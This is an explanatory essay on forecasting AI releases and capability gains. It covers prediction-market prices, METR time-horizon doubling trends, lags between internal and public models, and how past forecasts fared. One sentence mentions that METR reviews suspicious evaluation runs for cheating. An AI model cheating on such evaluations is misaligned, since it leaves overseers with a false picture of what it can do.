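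The displayed percentage hides some uncertainty. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* covers a different question, but its prices work the same way. For a valuation between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion, "yes" cost 68.3 cents and "no" cost 37.3. Buying "no" at 37.3 is equivalent to selling "yes" at 62.7, so the price was a range from 62.7 to 68.3 cents, and the site displayed the midpoint, 65.5%. For a valuation between $2.00 and $2.25 trillion, the range was 3.2 to 11.1 cents, so a displayed chance of 7% could mean anything from one in thirty to one in nine.

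The price of a contract with a fixed deadline also falls as the deadline approaches, even if traders hear no bad news, because fewer days are left for a release. If a new Opus is equally likely on any day, with an average wait of 75 days, a contract for a release by 31 December should cost 29 cents on 5 December and 14 cents on 20 December if there has been no release. Contracts with distant deadlines also tend to be slightly too cheap because buyers could earn interest on their money elsewhere. If savings earn 5% a year, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in a year is worth only about 95 cents today.

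The exact wording of a contract on an AI model release matters a lot. GPT-5.6 was in limited preview by the end of June 2026 but not yet generally released, so a contract on "release by 30 June" would have paid out only if previews counted. A contract on "Opus 6" could pay nothing even if Anthropic released a much better Opus under the name 5.6.

Prediction markets are most useful when the intervals between past releases are a poor guide, because traders can react to leaks, job moves and announced delays. Some traders may work for the developer and know the date. But when few people trade, one confident buyer can move the price a lot. If the market's forecast differs from the one based on intervals, it's worth checking whether traders have a specific reason before adopting theirs.

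### How much better the next version will be

A forecast of the next model's capability gain can use either the average gain per version or the gain per year. Recent Opus models gained an average of 3.1 ECI points per version, or 15.8 points a year. If the next Opus came 82 days after the last, the two methods would give almost the same forecast, 3.1 and 3.5 points. If it came after 120 days, the yearly rate would give 5.2 points, while the average per version would still give 3.1. The yearly rate is probably the better guide because it changed much less than the gain per version when Opus releases became more frequent.

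For the time horizon, the usual approach is to assume a constant doubling time:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/d)

The forecast starts with the horizon on a given date and applies a constant doubling time. If the horizon doubles every 7 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or 3.3, in a year. Halving the doubling time to 3.5 months squares that yearly growth factor, to 10.8. A 12-hour horizon would therefore reach 39 hours in a year at the slower rate and 129 hours at the faster one.

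The formula can also estimate past horizons. In the AXRP interview, Rein started from a horizon of about two hours in September 2025 and halved it for each seven months before that to work out when models could first do 15-minute tasks. Extending the calculation back to GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives about 6 minutes. METR's estimate for GPT-4 at the time was 5.4 minutes.

METR has published several doubling times, which depend on where the trend starts and which tasks it includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares its original tasks with a revised set:

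| Trend starts in | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth in one year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR rounds the doubling time of 196 days to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half. This rounding lowers the yearly growth from 3.6-fold to 3.3-fold.

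METR's revision of its task set made the recent trend steeper without any new progress by the models. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. On the new set, two versions of GPT-4, near the start of the trend, scored 35% and 57% lower than before, while GPT-5, near the end, scored 55% higher. METR considers the new set an improvement, but it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

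The doubling time for the revised trend since 2023 could be from 107 to 161 days, which implies yearly growth of 4.8-fold to 10.6-fold. METR gives no such range for the trend since 2024. The statistical model adds further uncertainty. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), capping task lengths at eight hours would lower the 50% horizon by 10% to 15%. At a doubling time of 131 days, that reduction equals three or four weeks of progress.

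### The starting point can matter more than the slope

Over a short period, the choice of H₀ often affects a forecast more than the doubling time does. For example, Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April 2026, 61 days after the release of Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. Extending that figure to the announcement date gives a forecast of 15 hours with the slowest of METR's revised doubling times and 19 hours with the fastest. But Opus 4.6's horizon had been well above expectations. A forecast that starts from Opus 4.5's horizon of 4.9 hours and uses the 131-day doubling time gives only 10 hours.

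Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, instead estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon from its benchmark scores. On the day the model was announced, before METR had published a horizon for it, he combined the scores into a single capability score and converted that to hours, using the relationship between capability score and horizon in earlier models. His preferred fit, to 14 models from o1 onwards, gave about 16 hours.

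This method uses the model's own scores, so it can pick up a jump that a trend would miss, but it only works once the developer has published them. The prediction also depends heavily on the choice of curve. Donahue fitted six curves to a larger set of 19 models and got predictions from 7.7 to 27.1 hours, even though the curves that gave the lowest and highest predictions both fitted the known models well. Mythos Preview scored about ten points higher than any model in his data, so each curve had to extend beyond the range where it could be checked.

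A trend over time also can't account for a new model size. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post on Mythos Preview, suspects that capability rises with the logarithm of a model's size as well as with time. If so, a developer that adds a larger tier gets a one-time gain in capability, and a forecaster needs to know which tier comes next and when.

By late 2026 the starting point had become harder to measure. METR regarded horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on the tasks it was using in May, and the title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update mentions the growing difficulty of measurement. If a forecast starts from an uncertain estimate of 20 hours, that uncertainty carries through to the result, on top of any the forecast itself adds. The formula also assumes that d stays constant. Cotra considers what would happen if d kept shrinking, in which case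 a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### From a trend to the date of a capability

To estimate when models will be able to do tasks of a given length, one solves the same formula for time:

t = t₀ + d × log₂(H / H₀)

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings above Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon in February 2026. At METR's three revised doubling times, models would reach a one-month horizon in February 2028, June 2027 or January 2027. These dates span thirteen months even though they all come from METR's data.

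These dates assume a model that succeeds half the time. Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks at that rate, but its horizon for 80% success was only 70 minutes. If the 80% horizon also doubles every 131 days, it will take more than 14 months to reach 12 hours. A buyer who can't easily check a model's work should probably forecast the 80% horizon.

Users also have to wait for a release. A developer's research may improve a little every day, but public capability stays flat until the next version comes out, then jumps. If the trend passes the required level the day after a launch, users wait for almost the whole interval. From a random day between November 2025 and September 2026, the average wait for the next Opus version was 31 days, which would move the June 2027 date to July. People willing to switch developers would wait less, because more companies could deliver it first.

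The easiest way to combine the uncertainties is by simulation. The forecaster picks a release date at random from the plausible intervals, picks a doubling time from its range, and calculates where the trend would be on that date. She then adds a random error, because individual models land above or below the trend, and repeats the process several thousand times. The forecast is the share of runs in which a good enough model is out by the deadline.

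Uncertainty about the release date adds little to the uncertainty in the next version's forecast time horizon. Opus intervals typically differ from their average by about 12 days. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 12-day difference changes the horizon by 7%, or 0.09 doublings. METR's error bars of about a factor of two correspond to a standard error of roughly half a doubling. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is √(0.5² + 0.09²) = 0.51 doublings, compared with 0.5 from measurement error alone.

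A deadline changes the forecast, because a release that comes even a day late doesn't count. If there is a 70% chance that the next version arrives in time and a 60% chance that it is good enough, multiplying them gives a 42% chance of having a good enough model by the deadline. This assumes that timing and quality are independent, and they often aren't. A developer may hold a model back to improve it, in which case versions that arrive early are less likely to be good enough, and the true chance is lower than 42%.

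### What the public dates hide

Public release dates leave out the time between finishing a model and releasing it. The public got Fable 5 in June 2026, 63 days after selected organisations got its close equivalent, Mythos Preview. June is the right date for that level of capability when predicting what ordinary customers can buy, but it is too late when judging what Anthropic could do. At a doubling time of 131 days, the 63-day difference changes the expected horizon by 40%.

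Developers can get a lot of use out of a model before they release it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, as saying that GPT-6 Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. He wrote that it had raised productivity so much that the team moved some plans forward by six months, so some products planned for mid-2027 would arrive at OpenAI's 2026 developer conference. If he is right, a model that is not yet in any public record can bring forward public releases, and a forecast based on earlier release intervals would not anticipate the change.

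METR's review of Anthropic provides the best outside view of unreleased models. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) lists the four unreleased models in its appendix, one of which dates from 2022. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Model 4 scored 178.6 on the AECI, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5, the best public Claude model when METR published. The 4.1-point gap equals 52 days of progress at the recent pace of 28.8 points a year, or 110 days at the earlier pace of 13.6.

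Four days after METR published, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored 179.4. Model 4 may well have been Fable 5.2 or an early version of it. If so, the public got it within a couple of months of training. dprkay found smaller gaps for Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, which scored 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of one pretrained model.

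But the gap can reopen quickly. By November, Anthropic's strongest unreleased model was already about three months of progress ahead of Fable 5.2 at the recent pace, or six months at the earlier pace.

Outsiders also hear about these models late. METR reviewed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July and agreed with the company that their catastrophic risk had been low, but the review didn't appear until 5 November, 113 days later. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that even METR didn't have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. Anthropic has better data for forecasting than anyone outside it. The material it showed METR included its own forecasts of a future model's results, according to a description by METR that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

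Even fully public models enter the record late. After release, METR took 15 days to publish a horizon for Opus 4.6, 36 for GPT-5.4 and 77 for Gemini 3 Pro. METR says an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because it involves about 1,000 runs and people have to check suspicious ones for cheating. METR also skips some releases.

### How much error a lag causes

If public models trail internal ones by L months, the internal horizon is higher by a factor of 2^(L/d). On the AECI, the gap is the yearly slope times the lag in years:

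| Lag | Internal horizon relative to public, d = 7 months | The same, d = 3.5 months | AECI gap at 13.6 points a year | AECI gap at 28.8 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 6.8 | 14.4 |

A one-month lag causes an error smaller than METR's usual measurement error and is hardly worth correcting for, but a six-month lag at the faster pace causes a larger one. Because the same lag causes more error when progress is faster, a correction that worked in 2024 would be too small now.

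A constant lag moves the whole trend to later dates but leaves its slope alone, so the estimated doubling time is still right. A changing lag distorts the slope as well. Suppose the lag shrinks from three months to one over a year. The public then sees 14 months of internal progress in 12 months, and a true doubling time of 131 days looks like 112. If the lag grows from one month to three, the public sees only 10 months of progress, and the doubling time looks like 157 days. In general,

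apparent doubling time = true doubling time × period / (period − increase in lag)

So a developer that starts releasing its models sooner after training can seem to have sped up its research.

Including internal models has changed one estimate. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 gave the company's speed-up as about 1.7 times, while METR's figure, which included the newer internal models, was about 1.9. In his view, someone who looks only at public models can still argue that Mythos Preview was a single step with no change of pace afterwards, but the internal scores rule this out. The difference between the two figures is well within METR's margin of error, so the internal models matter more for the shape of the trend than for its exact slope.

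New rules could narrow the gap. Amodei has suggested requiring companies to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes also requiring that the model be publicly available for at least 90 days first. Amodei's version would slow internal progress but could leave outsiders as uninformed as before. Under Patel's, a company could still keep a model secret but couldn't use it to build the next one, so it would have a strong reason to release each model soon after training.

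## How accurate have forecasts from release patterns been?

Simple forecasts based on past intervals would have missed the release dates of GPT-5 and GPT-6 by four to 16 months. Since early 2025, almost everyone forecasting capability has expected slower progress than there was. The forecasts that came closest extended the recent, faster trend. But an extrapolation that treated Mythos Preview as the start of a much faster trend was far too high.

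### Release dates

People had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023, and OpenAI released it in August 2025, so the early expectations were wrong by more than a year and a half. The release record wouldn't have helped much. Suppose a forecaster had predicted each whole-numbered GPT on the day the previous one came out:

| Model | Median of past intervals | Repeating the latest interval | Actual release |
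|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | June 2024 | December 2025 | August 2025 |
| GPT-6 | June 2027 | January 2028 | September 2026 |

The median gives a date 14 months too early for GPT-5 and nine months too late for GPT-6. Both actual intervals fell between the shortest and longest earlier ones, so a forecaster who gave only that range would have been right both times, but the range was more than two years wide.

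Prediction markets are harder to score. A price of 95 cents the day before a launch shows little skill, so a fair test would use prices from a fixed time before the launch, such as 90 days. GPT-5 and GPT-6 also provide only two outcomes, and a market that gave a release a 30% chance isn't necessarily wrong if the release happens.

Developers' statements have been more reliable, though vague. Sam Altman wrote in April 2025 that GPT-5 would come out in a few months, and it came out four months later. In September 2026, according to 新智元, Anthropic's Mike Krieger said that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 would arrive within weeks, and both were out by 9 November. The same article reported that most outsiders expected Gemini 4 around the end of the year. That forecast was slightly late, since Google had published a model card for Gemini 4 Argon by 21 November, when Naam cited it.

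Rumours can also predict releases more accurately than past release patterns do. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes speculation on 18 August that Anthropic was testing Fable 5.1 on some accounts and might release it soon. Anthropic released it two weeks later. The same article reports a theory from Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that "Mythos 2" was already trained and helping to train "Mythos 3". A commenter expected a release before the end of the year. Anthropic has released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 but no model called Mythos 2, so whether the commenter was right depends on what the name meant.

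Dborin gave the most precise date, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. He took the best score of any open-weight model (one that anyone can download), looked up how long ago closed models had reached it, and extrapolated the shrinking lag to zero. The trend did not hold, and on 3 December the best open-weight models were still some months behind.

### A model every day by early 2027

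A prediction Emad Mostaque made on 22 September 2026 is unresolved. He expected a new model every day by early 2027, based on a chart in which the interval between releases for OpenAI and Anthropic together fell from 73 days in 2023 to 18 in 2026.

On that chart, the interval halved about every 17 months. It would have to halve another 4.2 times to fall from 18 days to one, so the same pace would lead to daily releases in 2032. To reach that by the end of March 2027, the interval would have to halve every six and a half weeks.

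Counting more companies brings the target of one release a day closer. The twelve American and Chinese labs counted by 新智元 together released a flagship every 6.3 days, but that interval would still have to halve every ten weeks to meet the target. At the historical pace in the chart, they would reach one a day in about 2030.

The prediction has almost come true already if models are counted loosely enough. Tunguz counted about 20 a month, or one every day and a half. But that rate wasn't rising, and it would have to rise for the prediction to come true even by his count.

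A fair test would use 新智元's counting rule to check whether the same twelve labs release about 90 flagships between January and March 2027. The early signs are poor, since OpenAI and Anthropic launched general-purpose models on only six more dates between 22 September and 17 November, or one every nine days. Mostaque also made his prediction on a day when the two companies launched a total of three models, which is when a daily pace is easiest to imagine.

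### The 87-hour forecast for Mythos Preview

The boldest forecast of a jump came in spring 2026 from *Over eight months of progress in two*, which estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon from Anthropic's capability scores. It used the largest of Anthropic's speed-up estimates, 4.28 times, which places the break in the trend at Opus 4.6. Two months at that pace equal about 8.6 months at the old one. With a doubling every three months, that makes 2.86 doublings, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours:

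12 × 2^2.86 = 87 hours

The author then calculated that if the horizon kept doubling every month, it would reach 11,136 hours by the end of 2026, or more than five years of full-time work. (The calculation used seven more doublings, but almost nine months of the year remained, which would have given about 39,000 hours.) The author considered this unlikely and thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

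On 8 May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its public record. Its estimate was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. So the forecast jump was probably much too large, and the choice of breakpoint explains most of the excess:

| Method | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| Break at Opus 4.6, using Anthropic's fitted slopes | 87 hours |
| Break at Opus 4.6, using the gain the author read off Anthropic's chart | 48 hours |
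| Break at Opus 4.5, using Anthropic's fitted slopes | 32 hours |
| Donahue's conversion of benchmark scores | 16 hours |

The second and third rows use the same doubling time and the same public information as the first, and both results fall inside METR's interval. Anthropic picked its breakpoints after it knew Mythos Preview's score. If an analyst puts the break just before an unusually high score, the line after the break will always be steep.

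The starting point was also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6's 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Applying the same 2.86 doublings to both ends gives a range of 38 to 480 hours.

Donahue's forecast was much closer, but its exact match with METR's figure is partly luck. His method was typically off by only about 10% on models that METR had already measured, but it put Opus 4.6 at around 9 hours instead of 12. His forecasts for Mythos Preview ranged from 5.4 to 18.1 hours when he used each of six benchmarks alone. METR's own figure may also be too high, because it is uncertain how long the tasks take people. METR has estimated that correcting for this could cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, which would lower 16 hours to 11, but it couldn't rule out a cut of 60% or no cut at all.

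### What a test at its ceiling can refute

When a model does well on nearly all of a test's tasks, the result can show that a forecast was too low, but it is much weaker evidence that a forecast was too high. METR's result for Mythos Preview counts against the 7.7 hours predicted by the lowest of Donahue's curves. The result is less clearly evidence against the 87-hour forecast, even though 87 hours is above METR's interval, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on those tasks.

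METR had too few long tasks to distinguish reliably between forecasts of a 40-hour and an 87-hour horizon for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. If Mythos Preview's success rate fell with task length in the same way, it would succeed at 63% of 16-hour tasks with a 40-hour horizon and 73% with an 87-hour horizon. METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. Even if all of them took 16 hours, chance alone would typically shift the measured success rate by about eight points, nearly as much as the 10-point difference between the forecasts.

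Later tests had the same problem at first. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. By September, METR (2026) was basing its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, with only a few tests of its own.

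The June results are still evidence against monthly doubling. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about 365 hours, or nine working weeks, by the time Mythos 5 came out. METR instead judged the model roughly on trend and thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A 50% horizon requires less than full reliability, so this doesn't conclusively rule out monthly doubling.

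The November update by Kinniment and colleagues is stronger evidence because it added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 87 hours, monthly doubling would have given about 2,600 hours by GPT-6 Astra's release, some 65 times the reported 40 or so. Monthly doubling from METR's estimate of 16 hours would have given about 480, which is also far too high.

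The same figures also make the original 87-hour figure look doubtful. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September, a doubling time of 3.6 months implies a frontier of about 16 hours in April. This is only a rough check, because the two companies' models may be ahead of or behind the trend by different amounts, and METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. But if Mythos Preview really had an 87-hour horizon, OpenAI's best model five months later had a horizon less than half as long.

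### Eighteen months of forecasts

The broadest scoring of recent forecasts comes from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He compared his own predictions with those of AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions. Some of the results:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
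|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
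| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and Todd found that a good rule was to expect what they promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of an unusually fast takeoff, was among the most accurate forecasts. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Its revenue forecast was too low. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

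The mathematics forecast was the least accurate. The median forecast, from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, was wrong by about 28 years. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. He had assumed that a model that could solve hard problems with known answers might still be far from producing new ideas.

Todd blames two mistakes for forecasting progress that was too slow. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Halfway between Epoch AI's slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year is 11.9, and a forecast at that rate would be 5.4 points too low after 18 months if the faster trend held. The halfway guess is a defensible median for an unsure forecaster, but the forecast interval should then be wide enough to include both trends.

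His other mistake was to think in percentage points. On the logistic curve behind the ECI, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark takes almost as large a gain in capability as going from 10% to 20%, and about 3.5 times as large a gain as going from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next time will therefore predict much too little progress.

Most of the questions Todd cites depended on whether the post-2024 trend would continue, so the misses on them are closer to one piece of evidence than to a dozen. If progress slowed in 2027, the same forecasters could all overestimate it. Not every forecast was too low. Most people, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

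The accuracy of *AI 2027* also depends on the measure. The scenario's 80% time horizons look more than 110 times too long when compared with Naam's data on work inside OpenAI and Google. Mowshowitz, however, reads METR's finding of roughly doubled progress as several months ahead of the scenario. METR's test tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models do worse on messier work. Both assessments can therefore be true, since a forecast that is nearly right about benchmarks can still be far off about what a model does for its users.

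### Trend lines and judgement

Cotra's forecast is a good test of whether adjusting a trend by judgement helps, because she published both the trend and her adjustment. In January 2026, METR's long-run trend implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, and GPT-6 Astra later reached about 40 hours.

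Her judgement moved the forecast in the right direction, but only by about a quarter of a doubling, when a full doubling was needed. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4.9 hours with METR's 89-day doubling time since 2024 gives 44 hours at GPT-6 Astra's release. Using the 131-day doubling time since 2023 gives 22 hours.

The forecasts in Todd's table also seem to have depended largely on which trend the forecaster chose. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. At about that time, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. Starting from GPT-5's 25 minutes, those rates give horizons of 2.3 and 5.7 hours by the end of 2026. Most forecasters predicted 3 hours, which is close to the first figure, and Todd predicted 6 hours, which is close to the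 second.

The errors are easiest to compare in doublings, where +1 means a forecast twice as high as the measured horizon:

| Forecast | Predicted | Measured | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, end of 2026 | just under 20 hours | about 40 by November | −1.0 |
| Cotra's adjusted median, end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 by November | −0.7 |
| 89-day doubling, September 2026 | 44 hours | about 40 | +0.1 |
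| 87-hour extrapolation, April 2026 | 87 hours | at least 16 | up to +2.4 |
| Monthly doubling, September 2026 | 2,600 hours | about 40 | +6.0 |

The third row deserves less credit than a real forecast because it was calculated afterwards, with the rate that happened to fit. A forecaster in January could reasonably have chosen any of METR's published rates. But forecasts based on several years of models missed by a doubling or less, while the two that relied on Mythos Preview alone could miss by much more.

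### Reading too much into one release

People made the opposite mistake after GPT-5 and underestimated how fast progress would be. ryan_greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps. Six months after GPT-5, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

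In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread by tdo, one commenter called GPT-5's 25-minute horizon strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose graph showed 4 hours by the end of 2025. He couldn't see how a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon would appear that year. He was right about the year, since GPT-5.2 reached only 66 minutes in December. But a model reached 3 hours the following April. On this measure, the scenario was off by months, and its general pace held up better than he suggested.

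Another commenter pointed out that *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by the end of August, when the best model had scored 75%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026.

METR's usual error is a factor of two, or one doubling. At 135 days per doubling, a single measurement can make progress look four and a half months ahead of or behind schedule, which is longer than the interval between most releases.

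### Which forecasts people remember

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five of its 12 forecasts, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code.

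Five forecasts are too few to estimate a general success rate. If one in five comes true, the real rate for forecasts of this kind could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. How the forecasts were selected is a bigger problem, because a bold promise with a short deadline attracts attention and fails on a date that everyone can check. Few people remember a cautious forecast of 32% on a mathematics benchmark, even when the actual score is 94%.

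Grading by deadline also hides how wrong a forecast was. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, so Amodei's prediction looks about a year too early, while the prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 still hasn't come true. Both are misses in the ledger. Recording the error in months would distinguish them. It would also show when something happened sooner than forecast, which a list of missed deadlines leaves out.
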